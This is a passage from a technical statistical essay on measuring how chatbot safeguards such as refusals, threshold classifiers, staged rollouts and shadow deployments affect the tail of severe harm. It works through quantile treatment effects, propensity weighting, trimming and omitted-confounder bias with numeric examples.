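Llama-2-13b-chat's refusals were so predictable that they left few comparable answers, and the AIPW estimate therefore relied heavily on extrapolation. Trimming the most predictable cases moved the estimate from −24.5 to −18.0. Kireyev excluded the model from the main results because its interval was 23 points wide.

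Several checks support the main findings. The refusal rate of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo tripled in four months, but adding the date as a covariate changed the estimates in the largest samples by at most 0.13 points. A second judge gave smaller but still significant effects for all three GPT-4 versions, but the effect for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant. Kireyev also used Rosenbaum's sensitivity measure to estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. A feature of the prompt, such as its style, could still bias the estimates if the embedding misses it and it affects both the model and the user.

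Kireyev's outcome is the average rate at which people continue a conversation, which does not measure harm. A user might leave after a refusal because they gave up on a dangerous plan or because they went to a less cautious chatbot. Severe harm could in principle replace continuation as the outcome, but there would be few cases to study. If one in a thousand of the 30,467 answered conversations in the largest sample ended in severe harm, there would be about 30 severe cases, many of them from prompts that the model almost always treats the same way. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated a safeguard's QTE from AI logs.

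### Users who try again after a refusal

In the main results, refusals seemed to make users substantially more likely to write again only with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kireyev traced this to persistent users. In that sample, 41% of messages after a refusal were empty, which prompts the model for a new reply, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell from about 7 points in the original matched pairs to 1.9, and its interval included zero.

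Repeated attempts cause two problems. The first is false precision, because thirty conversations from one person carry less information than thirty from different people. Treating each GPT-3.5 Turbo conversation as independent would have given an interval of +6.0 to +10.3, which would have looked like strong evidence that refusals keep people engaged. Grouping the conversations by user made the standard error 6.55 times larger.

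The other problem is bias, which wider intervals do not fix. Suppose 100 users each want a severely harmful answer and the model refuses half the time, at random. Each user opens new conversations until the model answers. On average, this produces 100 refused conversations, none of them severe, and 100 answered ones, all severe. Comparing conversations makes refusals look perfectly effective, although all 100 users got what they wanted.

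The comparison fails because the conversations are not independent. A better analysis would group users by whether the model refused their first such request, then score each user's worst outcome over the following week. In this example, each group would have about 50 users, all with severe scores, so the estimated effect would correctly be zero.

Retrying is common beyond this sample. In the main results, 58% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated it. These percentages exclude users who stopped writing or tried again in a new conversation, so they don't show how many people eventually succeeded.

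### A classifier's threshold

Many classifiers score each message and trigger a safeguard when the score passes a fixed threshold. Messages just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, but normally only those above it trigger the safeguard. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups.

The best large example is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a study of 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored the comments for violence and incitement, and Facebook hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The paper points out that malicious users could have exploited a randomised experiment by posting more harmful comments.

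The threshold did not decide every case, because Facebook also acted on user reports and other systems could exempt a comment. The analysis allows for this with a ratio:

effect at the threshold = jump in the average outcome ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted

For example, if the share of comments deleted jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold and later violations fall by an average of 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of a deletion is −0.06 ÷ 0.5, or −0.12. This estimate applies only to comments that Facebook deleted solely because they passed the threshold.

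Among people without a recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 just below the threshold. They also wrote 4.6 fewer comments that week, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, the reduction in violations remained, but the effect on the number of comments was no longer detectable. Hiding comments had no significant effect on either outcome.

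An operator with a chat classifier could use the same design for severe harm by replacing the average number of violations with the share of users above a chosen severity level. The log would have to include the classifier's score for every message, including those it allowed. The result would apply only to messages near the blocking threshold. The most dangerous messages usually score far above it, where the classifier blocks nearly everything and leaves too few allowed messages for a comparison. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that hiding might have worked better at a different threshold.

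Users who reword a blocked request until it passes can also undermine this design, because the messages just below the threshold will then include more from persistent users than the messages just above it. Using only each user's first message near the threshold, as the Facebook study did for first comments, reduces this problem.

### Gradual rollouts and optional settings

Companies often release a safeguard in stages. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that parental controls and routing for sensitive conversations would arrive within a month. During a staged release, some people have the safeguard while others are still waiting. If the company chooses the first group at random, the rollout is an experiment until everyone has the safeguard, and an analyst can compare any part of the harm distribution between the two groups.

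If the company introduces the safeguard first in certain countries or subscription plans, those users may already differ from the rest. The usual approach is to compare how much each group changed. Suppose that severe cases per 100,000 conversations fall from 100 to 60 in countries with the safeguard and from 80 to 70 in countries still waiting for it. The estimated effect is a reduction of 40 minus 10, or 30 cases per 100,000 conversations. This assumes that severe harm would have followed the same trend in both groups without the safeguard. Similar trends in mean harm are weak evidence for that assumption, because mild cases can dominate the mean.

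The estimate of −30 would also be imprecise. With 100,000 conversations in each group and period, its standard error from chance alone would be about 18, so the data would be compatible with no effect. A longer rollout would make the estimate more precise, but companies have a reason to finish quickly if they think a safeguard prevents serious harm.

Optional settings are harder to study because people choose them for reasons that affect harm. For example, parents can use ChatGPT's parental controls by linking their account to their teenager's, with the teenager's permission. Some parents do this because they are generally careful, which would make the controls look more effective than they are. Others may do it after a frightening incident, which would make the controls look harmful. The log rarely shows the parents' reason. Comparing the same teenager before and after doesn't solve this,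 since a crisis that led the parents to act might have passed without the controls.

ChatGPT's age prediction offers a better opportunity. OpenAI gives users the under-18 version when its system is unsure of their age. Adults just on either side of the system's confidence threshold may be similar, so if the log recorded the confidence level, an analyst could compare them with a regression discontinuity design. The analyst would have to keep adults in their original group even if they later verified their age, because those who leave the under-18 version may differ from those who stay.

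### Before and after a release

When everyone gets a safeguard at once, the only comparison within the platform is with an earlier period. The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI, which updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and compared it with the version from 15 August. The company estimated how much less often the new model's responses fell short of OpenAI's guidelines in real use, and also tested both versions on difficult conversations.

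| Type of conversation | Estimated reduction in real use | Failures in tests, old and new model | Reduction in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 73% and 8% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% and 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% and 3% | 94% |

The reductions in real use are large and probably reflect some genuine improvement, but they don't isolate the effect of the new model. Around the same time, OpenAI added crisis hotlines, routed sensitive conversations to other models and introduced reminders to take breaks. Its figure for self-harm explicitly covers the model and additional safeguards together. The users may have changed too, for example because the school year had started.

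The outcome is also an average. It counts every response that does not fully comply with the guidelines, whether the fault is slight or could endanger someone's life. Suppose the old model gave 1,000 such responses, 20 of them dangerous, and the new model gave 350, again with 20 dangerous. OpenAI could correctly report a 65% reduction even though the number of dangerous responses had not changed. Separate figures for each level of severity would show whether this happened, but OpenAI did not publish them. It warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can have a large effect on the reported numbers.

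This is one reason OpenAI also relies on tests, whose designers can include as many severe situations as they want instead of waiting for them to occur in a log. But the size of an improvement in a test is a poor guide to its size in real use. The tests suggested a larger reduction than OpenAI estimated in real use for two of the three types of conversation, and a slightly smaller one for self-harm.

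The choice of test cases may explain part of the difference. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test sets concentrate on cases that existing models handled badly, and their error rates do not represent average traffic. Testing on an old model's weak points favours its replacement, because a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would still score better.

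The gains that OpenAI reported in May 2026 all come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These results are good evidence that the model handles such situations better, but they don't show how often the situations arise or whether fewer users came to severe harm.

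### Running a safeguard without acting on it

A company can also run a new classifier on live traffic and record its outputs without acting on them, which is called a shadow deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment at Anthropic of a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first classifier that used little compute checked all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 and passed about 5.5% of it to a more accurate one. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

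The comparison with earlier systems is not entirely clear, because an earlier paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of that older design. In any case, a low refusal rate mainly shows that the classifier rarely interrupts people. The published figures don't include harm scores for the traffic, so they can't show how much severe harm the classifier would have prevented.

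A shadow deployment would be unusually informative if the conversations have harm scores. The classifier does not act, so the log records how every conversation goes without intervention, including those the classifier would have stopped. The analyst can set the scores of the flagged conversations to zero, recalculate the quantiles and exceedance probabilities, and compare them with the originals. Both versions cover the same users, so there is no confounding to remove. The flag rate also limits the possible benefit. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are severe, a classifier that flags 50 can stop at most half of the severe ones.

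The same log would help separate the classifier's contribution from the model's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that reported safety figures usually combine the guardrail's refusals with the model's, so a developer may credit the guardrail with refusals that were the model's own. In a shadow deployment, the analyst can see which flagged requests the model refused without the classifier's help.

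Setting the flagged scores to zero assumes that a blocked user gives up. The high rate of repeated requests in Kireyev's data makes this doubtful, and a shadow deployment can't test it because it blocks nobody. So the calculation is best treated as an upper estimate of the direct benefit. It can then be compared with outcomes for the same kinds of users once the classifier is on.

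## Estimating the effect at a high quantile by weighting

If a log contains the confounders, an analyst can correct for them by giving some conversations more weight than others. The standard method for quantiles comes from Firpo (2007), *Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of Quantile Treatment Effects*, and doesn't require a model of how the quantiles depend on the covariates.

### Firpo's estimator step by step

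Suppose a log holds 10,000 conversations. Before each conversation began, the operator rated it as low-risk or high-risk from the account's history. A score of 80 or more counts as severe. To keep the arithmetic simple, every severe conversation scores 80 and every other conversation scores 10.

| | Without the safeguard | Severe | With the safeguard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 6,000 | 12 (0.2%) | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) |
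| High-risk | 500 | 20 (4%) | 1,500 | 30 (2%) |
| All | 6,500 | 32 (0.49%) | 3,500 | 32 (0.91%) |

The severe rate is half as high with the safeguard in both risk groups, but nearly twice as high overall. This is because the operator used the safeguard mainly on high-risk conversations. Firpo's estimator corrects for this in four steps:

1. Estimate the propensity score, e(X). With many covariates, analysts usually fit a logistic regression, and the choice of covariates can decide whether the comparison is fair for severe harm. Here the score is simply the share of each risk group that had the safeguard, which is 0.25 for low-risk conversations and 0.75 for high-risk ones.
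2. Give each conversation with the safeguard a weight of 1/e(X), and each one without it a weight of 1/(1 − e(X)). A low-risk conversation had a one in four chance of getting the safeguard, so each one that got it stands for four. The weights with the safeguard are 4 for low-risk and 4/3 for high-risk conversations. Without it, they are 4/3 and 4.
3. Find the weighted quantile of the scores with the safeguard, and separately the weighted quantile without it.
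4. Subtract the quantile without the safeguard from the quantile with it.

After weighting, each side represents all 10,000 conversations. Severe conversations have a total weight of 96 without the safeguard (12 × 4/3 plus 20 × 4) and 48 with it (2 × 4 plus 30 × 4/3). The severe rate is therefore 0.96% without the safeguard and 0.48% with it, so weighting reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

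Weighting also reverses the sign of the QTE at the 0.993 quantile. This quantile is the cutoff for the top 0.7% of outcomes, so it is 80 if more than 0.7% of conversations are severe and 10 otherwise. In the raw data, it is 10 without the safeguard and 80 with it, a QTE of +70. In the weighted data, it is 80 without the safeguard and 10 with it, a QTE of −70.

#### The check function

To find a weighted quantile, Firpo's method minimises a penalty called the check function. For a candidate value q and a score Y, the penalty is:

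ρ(Y − q) = τ × (Y − q) if Y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − Y) if Y is at or below q

At τ = 0.993, the penalty is 0.993 for each point by which a score exceeds q and 0.007 for each point by which it falls short. The estimated quantile is the q that gives the lowest total penalty when each conversation's penalty is multiplied by its weight. Because scores above q are penalized much more heavily than scores below it, only about 0.7% of the total weight lies above the estimate.

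In the example, only 10 and 80 need checking:

| | Total penalty at q = 10 | Total penalty at q = 80 | Estimated quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 0.993 × 70 × 96 = 6,673 | 0.007 × 70 × 9,904 = 4,853 | 80 |
| With the safeguard | 0.993 × 70 × 48 = 3,336 | 0.007 × 70 × 9,952 = 4,876 | 10 |

An equivalent method is to sort the scores and add up the weights from the bottom until they reach 99.3% of the total. Wu and Chen (2025), in *A Unified Approach for Estimating Various Treatment Effects in Causal Inference*, write this as a weighted distribution function:

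F₁(y) = (total weight of safeguard conversations scoring y or less) ÷ (total weight of safeguard conversations)

In this example, the weights on each side add up to 10,000, but with a fitted propensity model they usually don't. Dividing by their actual total keeps the estimated shares between 0 and 1. It also slightly reduces the influence of extreme weights, because an unusually large weight increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

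#### Why averaging the effects within groups does not work

Analysts can estimate the ATE separately for low-risk and high-risk conversations and then average the results, but Sun and colleagues point out that this generally fails for the QTE. In the example, fewer than 0.7% of low-risk conversations are severe with or without the safeguard, so their 0.993 quantile is 10 either way. More than 0.7% of high-risk conversations are severe either way, so their 0.993 quantile is always 80. The QTE is therefore zero within both groups, but −70 for the whole platform. Ordinary quantile regression with covariates has the same problem, because it estimates effects among conversations with the same characteristics.

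### How much information the weights leave

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer conversations. A common summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For conversations with the safeguard, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 34,667 (2,000 × 16 plus 1,500 × 16/9). The effective sample size is therefore about 2,885, compared with 3,500 actual conversations. For conversations without the safeguard, it is about 5,357, compared with 6,500.

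The estimated severe rate is less precise without the safeguard than with it, although the effective sample sizes suggest the opposite. Its standard error is 0.18 percentage points without the safeguard and 0.09 with it. The standard error is larger without the safeguard because the 20 severe high-risk conversations there have a weight of 4 each, so they supply 80 of the 96 weighted severe cases. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the weights, not on which conversations turned out badly. An analyst studying severe harm should also report the number of severe conversations on each side and how much of the weighted total comes from the few largest weights.

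### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting gives the wrong answer if the propensity model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator adds an outcome model, which predicts harm from the covariates, and is right in large samples if either model is correct. Wu, Li and Shepherd (2026) develop one for quantiles in *Doubly Robust Estimators of Quantile Treatment Effects With Semiparametric Cumulative Probability Models*. Their estimator has the same structure as the AIPW method that Kireyev used for average effects.

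Let m(X) be the predicted chance that a conversation with covariates X would be severe with the safeguard on, and let S be 1 if it was severe and 0 if not. For n conversations in total, the estimate of the severe rate with the safeguard is:

severe rate = average of m(X) over all conversations + (1/n) × [sum over safeguard conversations of (S − m(X))/e(X)]

The first part contains the outcome model's prediction, and the second part corrects it. In the example, the true rate is 0.48%, and a model that ignores the risk level treats all conversations alike.

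| Outcome model | Propensity model | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses risk level | Ignores it | 0.48% | 0 | 0.48% |
| Ignores it | Uses risk level | 0.91% | −0.43 points | 0.48% |
| Ignores it | Ignores it | 0.91% | 0 | 0.91% |

Double robustness protects against an error in one of the two models, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, but not against a confounder that the log doesn't record or that the analyst left out of both models. When both models leave out the risk level, for example, the estimate is the same as the raw rate.

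To estimate a quantile, the analyst repeats the calculation at every score, with S meaning "above this score", and finds the lowest score that at most a fraction 1 − τ of conversations exceed. This requires a prediction for every possible score. *Localized Debiased Machine Learning* (Kallus, Mao and Uehara, 2019) avoids most of these predictions by first making a rough estimate of the quantile by weighting alone, then training a classifier to predict whether a conversation scores above that single value. The models are fitted on different parts of the data from those used for the final estimate, so that a flexible machine learning model can't overfit the conversations it makes predictions for. An exceedance probability is even simpler to estimate, because the analyst has already fixed the threshold. Wu and colleagues note that its treatment effect is the ATE of a yes-or-no outcome, so any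 good method for averages will work.

Wu and colleagues' simulations show that an outcome model can include the right covariates and still give a biased estimate. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases with a skewed outcome and a true effect of 5.9 at the median. When the propensity model left out an important covariate, an older doubly robust estimator was off by 0.53 on average. Its outcome model included that covariate but used a bell curve for the outcome. Taking logarithms of the outcome reduced the error to 0.28. Wu and colleagues' estimator, which uses only the ranking of the outcomes, was off by 0.03. A ranking model also suits harm scores well, because they are heavily skewed and the distances between their levels are often arbitrary. However, the simulations did not test quantiles above the 90th percentile.

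Matching similar conversations, which Kireyev also tried, avoids the weights but works poorly with many covariates. Jin (2026), in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, proves that one-to-one matching can support valid confidence intervals for QTEs with up to three continuous covariates if untreated cases are plentiful. With four or more, which most logs would need, the remaining differences within matched pairs can be too large to ignore.

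### Confidence intervals

For an ordinary sample of n scores, the variance of an estimated quantile is approximately:

variance = τ(1 − τ) ÷ (n × f²)

Here f is the density at the quantile, meaning the share of conversations per point of score around that value. The share of sampled scores below the true quantile varies by chance, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, with variance τ(1 − τ)/n. An error of 0.1% of conversations moves the estimated quantile only slightly where scores are dense, but may move it many points where they are sparse. Dividing by the density converts the error in the share into an error in the score, and the density is squared because variance is in squared units.

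Suppose the effective sample size is 2,885. At the 0.99 quantile, the estimated share of conversations below the quantile has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. The standard error of the quantile itself is about 1.9 points if 0.1% of conversations fall in each one-point range of scores near it, and about 19 points if only 0.01% do. Moving from the median to the 0.99 quantile reduces τ(1 − τ) from 0.25 to 0.0099, but the density usually falls fast enough to make the quantile estimate less precise.

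Using the effective sample size for n is only an approximation because, as noted above, large weights may belong to unusually harmful conversations. Firpo's full variance formula uses the actual weighted outcomes and accounts for the propensity score being estimated. It still requires estimating the density, which is difficult where there are few scores. Li and Castro-Camilo explain that the usual theory breaks down near the extremes, where the density may approach zero, and that estimating quantiles beyond the highest scores in the log requires a separate model of the tail.

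The formula also fails when scores have only a few levels, because the density is then undefined. An exceedance probability avoids this problem. In the example, the safeguard lowers the severe rate by 0.48 points. If the conversations are independent, the standard error is 0.20 and the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.88.

Wu and colleagues' study of HIV treatment gave clear evidence about the share of patients below a threshold, the level at which virus can be detected, but very little about a high quantile. They compared two types of drug regimen among 2,669 adults. After six months, 77% had undetectable virus, much as most conversations have a harm score of zero. Starting the newer regimen raised the estimated share with undetectable virus by 11 percentage points, with an interval of 4 to 19. It lowered the 95th percentile of the amount of virus by an estimated 3,723 copies per millilitre, but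 the interval ran from a fall of 14,123 to a rise of 2,519.

#### Resampling users

The analyst can use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty without estimating a density. The analyst draws a new sample from the log randomly with replacement, recalculates the effect, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In Firpo's simulations, bootstrap standard errors were close to those from the formula. Wu and colleagues found that the bootstrap also worked when one of the two models was wrong, whereas a common formula for doubly robust estimates greatly overstated the variance when the outcome model was wrong.

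For a chat log, the analyst should resample users instead of conversations and include all of each chosen user's conversations. Each repetition should also refit the propensity model, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty in the weights. Suppose that the 20 severe high-risk conversations without the safeguard came from four users, five each. The standard error of the effect would roughly double, from 0.20 to 0.41 points, and the interval would include zero. An analyst who resampled conversations would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had clearly worked.

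Resampling users is standard practice for grouped data, but Wu and colleagues leave extending their doubly robust method to such data for future work. Resampling also can't make up for a lack of users. If only four users had severe conversations, about 2% of the resamples would include none of them, and the interval would be unreliable.

### Extreme weights and trimming

A conversation that ran without the safeguard, when it had a 1% chance of doing so, gets a weight of 100. Firpo's 2007 supplement to the original paper shows how much one heavily weighted case can distort a distribution. It estimates the effect of a job training programme on men's earnings by comparing 185 participants with 2,490 men from a national survey. One man in the survey closely resembled the participants, so he had a weight of 0.36, while the median weight was about one in a million. Largely because of him, every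 percentile from the 39th to the 63rd of the weighted distribution was $2,305, his reported earnings.

The programme had also been run as a randomised experiment, so Firpo could check the weighted estimates against its results. The average effect was $1,163 by weighting and $1,794 in the experiment, and the gap was small compared with its standard error of $1,861. At the 0.75 quantile, the effect was $5,949 by weighting and $2,349 in the experiment, and the gap was twice its standard error. Hidden confounding may explain part of the gap at the 0.75 quantile. An analyst who checked only the average would have had little reason to doubt the method.

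Weighting can give poor estimates at a high quantile even with a good propensity model. In Sun and colleagues' simulations at the 0.95 quantile, with 2,000 cases per dataset, weighting worked well when confounding was weak, but when it was strong, the estimates had large errors and their confidence intervals often missed the true effect, although the propensity model was correct.

*Estimating quantile treatments without strict overlap* (Avella Medina, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2025) studies cases where propensity scores come arbitrarily close to zero. If such scores are common enough, the errors no longer follow a bell curve, and they also shrink more slowly than usual as the sample grows. For example, if the share of conversations with a propensity score below t is proportional to the square root of t for small t, halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of the usual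 four.

#### What trimming leaves out

The usual remedy is trimming. Kireyev kept only cases with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, a range that *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) calls a popular rule of thumb. In that paper's simulations of a different design, however, standard errors were smallest with milder cut-offs of 0.025 or 0.05. Trimming makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining cases.

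Suppose the example log also has 200 very high-risk conversations. The operator used the safeguard on 190 of them, 38 of which were severe, and left it off for the other 10, two of which were severe. The severe rate is 20% either way, so the safeguard doesn't help in these conversations. They are 2% of the new total of 10,200, but without the safeguard they would account for 29% of severe harm. Their propensity score is 0.95, so the rule of thumb removes them.

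The table compares trimming with two alternatives. Capping keeps every conversation but limits its weight, here to 10. Overlap weighting, which Sun and colleagues adapted to quantiles, weights each conversation by the probability of the condition it did not get, which is 1 − e(X) for conversations with the safeguard and e(X) for those without it.

| Method | Severe rate without | Severe rate with | Estimated reduction |
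|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1.33% | 0.86% | 35% |
| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | 0.96% | 0.48% | 50% |
| Capping weights at 10 | 1.15% | 0.86% | 25% |
| Overlap weights | 1.06% | 0.58% | 45% |

Only the full weights represent all 10,200 conversations, but their estimate depends heavily on the two severe conversations among the ten without the safeguard. Each has a weight of 20, so one more severe case would raise the estimated reduction from 35% to 44%. Trimming and overlap weighting both give correct estimates, but for a less dangerous population. Trimming avoids the instability by leaving out the conversations where the safeguard fails, while overlap weighting keeps them but reduces their share of the total from 2% to 0.5%.

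Capping has a different drawback in that it brings back some of the original confounding. It halves the weight of the very high-risk conversations without the safeguard but leaves the weight of those with it unchanged, so the two groups are no longer alike. Avella Medina and colleagues still found that capping can reduce the overall error, because the gain in stability may outweigh the bias. They suggest choosing the cap by estimating the bias and the gain in stability from the data.

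For severe harm, the analyst should report the results with and without trimming and describe the conversations that trimming removed, especially how many were severe. Here trimming removed 38 of the 70 severe cases with the safeguard, so the 50% reduction may not hold where most of the harm occurs.

### Estimating many quantiles at once

Analysts often plot the QTE across a range of quantiles to see where an effect begins. A separate 95% interval at each quantile is misleading in such a plot, because the chance that at least one interval misses the true effect is greater than 5%. With 20 independent estimates, it would be 64%. The chance is lower when estimates at neighbouring quantiles err together, as they tend to do. An analyst who searches the curve for a significant reduction may therefore find one by chance.

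A joint band is wide enough to contain the whole curve 95% of the time. The analyst can build one from the same bootstrap samples:

1. At each quantile, divide the difference between the bootstrap estimate and the original estimate by the standard error.
2. For each bootstrap sample, record the largest of these values across all the quantiles, ignoring the sign.
3. Find the value that 95% of the recorded maximums do not exceed, and use it in place of the usual 1.96 at every quantile.

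Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data*, construct joint bands with a multiplier bootstrap, which gives each case a random weight instead of drawing new samples. Their theory covers a range of quantiles fixed in advance and requires the density to stay above a positive minimum throughout that range. This density requirement is hard to defend for the far tail of a harm score.

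According to *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023), an analyst can reject any hypothesized curve that falls outside the band, even at a single quantile. For example, if the band lies entirely below zero at the 0.995 quantile, the analyst can claim a reduction there despite having looked at many other quantiles. The band is wider at each quantile than an ordinary interval for that quantile alone. An operator who cares about only one severity threshold, fixed in advance, can report the ordinary interval instead.

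## Why a confounder of severe harm can be invisible in the mean

Weighting corrects only for the covariates in the propensity model. A log may contain hundreds of possible covariates, and using them all tends to make the weights more extreme, so analysts usually drop some. Most advice on which to drop is meant for estimating average effects, and following it can remove a covariate that is essential for estimating effects in the tail.

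### The four kinds of covariate

| Kind of covariate | Affects who gets the safeguard | Affects the outcome | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Outcome-only | No | Yes | Keep |
| Treatment-only | Yes | No | Drop |
| Irrelevant | No | No | Drop |

De and Huling (2025), in *Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data*, use the same four kinds but call the last three precision, instrumental and null variables. Leaving out a confounder biases the estimate. Outcome-only covariates cause no systematic bias, but in any one log they will differ slightly between the two groups by chance. According to *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, adjusting for them removes that difference and makes the estimate more precise, whereas adjusting for treatment-only covariates can make it less precise.

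*Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) explains that adjusting for a treatment-only covariate can also amplify the bias from a confounder that is missing from the log. The adjustment removes harmless variation in who got the safeguard, so the hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

VanderWeele recommends adjusting for every covariate that causes the treatment, the outcome or both, unless it is known to cause only the treatment. He also recommends adjusting for stand-ins for unmeasured confounders. Adjusting for everything recorded before treatment is not always safe. If a covariate results from two hidden factors, one affecting the treatment and the other the outcome, adjusting for it introduces bias.

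Read literally, this advice covers confounders of severe harm, since anything that causes severe harm is a cause of the outcome. It can fail when an analyst doesn't know what causes the outcome and instead checks which covariates predict its mean. Shoji, Tsuchida and Yadohisa (2024), in *Quantile Outcome Adaptive Lasso*, point out that a covariate can change the spread of a bell curve, and therefore its quantiles, without moving its centre. For example, if a trait doubles the standard deviation from 1 to 2 but leaves the mean unchanged, the share of outcomes more than 3 above the mean rises from 0.13% to 6.7%.

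### A safeguard that does nothing

Suppose half of a platform's users have a trait, U. Users with U have a 3% chance of a harm score of 100 and otherwise score 0. Users without U always score 3. Mean harm is 3 in both groups, but all the severe harm happens to users with U.

The operator introduces a safeguard that has no effect on anyone. It reaches 80% of users with U and 20% of the others.

| | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard | All users, with or without it |
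|---|---|---|---|
| Users with U | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Users without U | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Severe cases | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Mean harm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Severe rate | 2.4% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 quantile | 100 | 3 | 100 |

Comparing means correctly shows no effect, but comparing rates of severe harm makes the safeguard appear to quadruple severe harm. The estimated QTE at the 0.99 quantile is +97, while the true value is zero.

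If the safeguard had instead reached 20% of users with U and 80% of the others, the two columns would swap. The same useless safeguard would appear to cut severe harm by 75%, with a QTE of −97. This error is more dangerous because an operator would have little reason to question a welcome result. A larger log would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

Estimating the safeguard's effect on the tail requires adjusting for U. With U in the propensity model, the weights are 1.25 and 5, and the weighted number of severe cases is 150 out of 10,000 both with and without the safeguard. But an analyst who checked whether U predicts mean harm would find that it does not. Since U strongly predicts who gets the safeguard, it would look like a covariate that predicts only treatment, which analysts are usually advised to drop. Keeping U would also reduce the effective sample size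 on each side from 5,000 to 3,200, because the weights are unequal.

### The size of the bias

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) proves a general formula for the bias from leaving out a confounder. The bias equals the covariance between two errors that the omission causes, one in the predicted outcome and one in the weights. The theorem covers averages, and the paper leaves quantile effects to future work. But the outcome can be yes-or-no, such as whether a harm score is at or below q, so applying the theorem at every q gives a formula for the bias across the whole distribution. The derivation below extends the theorem in this way and does not appear in the paper.

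Let V be the covariates that the analyst keeps and U the one left out, and assume that V and U together include every confounder. Three quantities matter:

- e(V,U) is the true probability of getting the safeguard.
- e(V) is the probability that the analyst uses, which is the average of e(V,U) among users with the same V.
- F₁(q | V,U) is the probability that a user would score q or less with the safeguard.

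The derivation takes three steps:

1. Among users with the same V, those who have the safeguard and score q or less make up a share equal to the average of e(V,U) × F₁(q | V,U). Weighting divides this by e(V).
2. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The weighted share is therefore the correct share, F₁(q | V), plus Cov(F₁(q | V,U), e(V,U) | V) ÷ e(V).
3. Averaging over V gives the error for the whole platform.

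bias in the share at or below q = average over V of [Cov(F₁(q | V,U), e(V,U) | V) ÷ e(V)]

The bias in the share above q has the same size and the opposite sign. For users without the safeguard, the formula is the same except that 1 − e replaces e and F₀ replaces F₁.

In the example there is no V, and U splits the users into equal halves. The halves differ by 3 percentage points in their severe rates and by 0.6 in their probabilities of getting the safeguard. Because the halves are equal, the covariance is a quarter of the product of these differences, or 0.45 points. Dividing by 0.5, the overall share with the safeguard, gives a bias of 0.9 points. The true rate of 1.5% therefore appears in the table as 2.4% with the safeguard and 0.6% without it.

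To turn an error in a share into an error in a quantile, the analyst divides by the density, f(q), as when calculating a standard error:

bias in the quantile ≈ −(bias in the share at or below q) ÷ f(q)

*Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment* (2020) also divides by the density to separate an apparent quantile effect from its bias. Where scores are sparse, as in the tail, this division magnifies confounding as it does chance error, but more data reduces only the chance error. When scores have only a few levels, the approximation fails and the quantile either does not change or jumps, as it does from 3 to 100 in the example.

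#### How the errors cancel in the mean

The bias in the mean has the same form, with the expected score m₁(V,U) in place of F₁:

bias in the mean = average over V of [Cov(m₁(V,U), e(V,U) | V) ÷ e(V)]

De and Huling likewise express the bias of a weighted average effect entirely in terms of expected outcomes. A covariate that does not change the expected outcome therefore drops out of the formula, however much it affects the rest of the distribution.

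For scores that are never negative, the mean is the share of users above a threshold, added up over every possible threshold from zero upwards. The bias in the mean is therefore the sum of the biases at all the thresholds, and positive and negative ones can cancel. In the example, among users with the safeguard:

| Thresholds | True share above | Estimated share above | Bias | Range of scores | Contribution to the mean |
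|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 51.5% | 22.4% | −29.1 points | 3 | −0.873 |
| 3 to 100 | 1.5% | 2.4% | +0.9 points | 97 | +0.873 |

The group with the safeguard has too few mildly harmed users and too many severely harmed ones, and the two errors cancel exactly.

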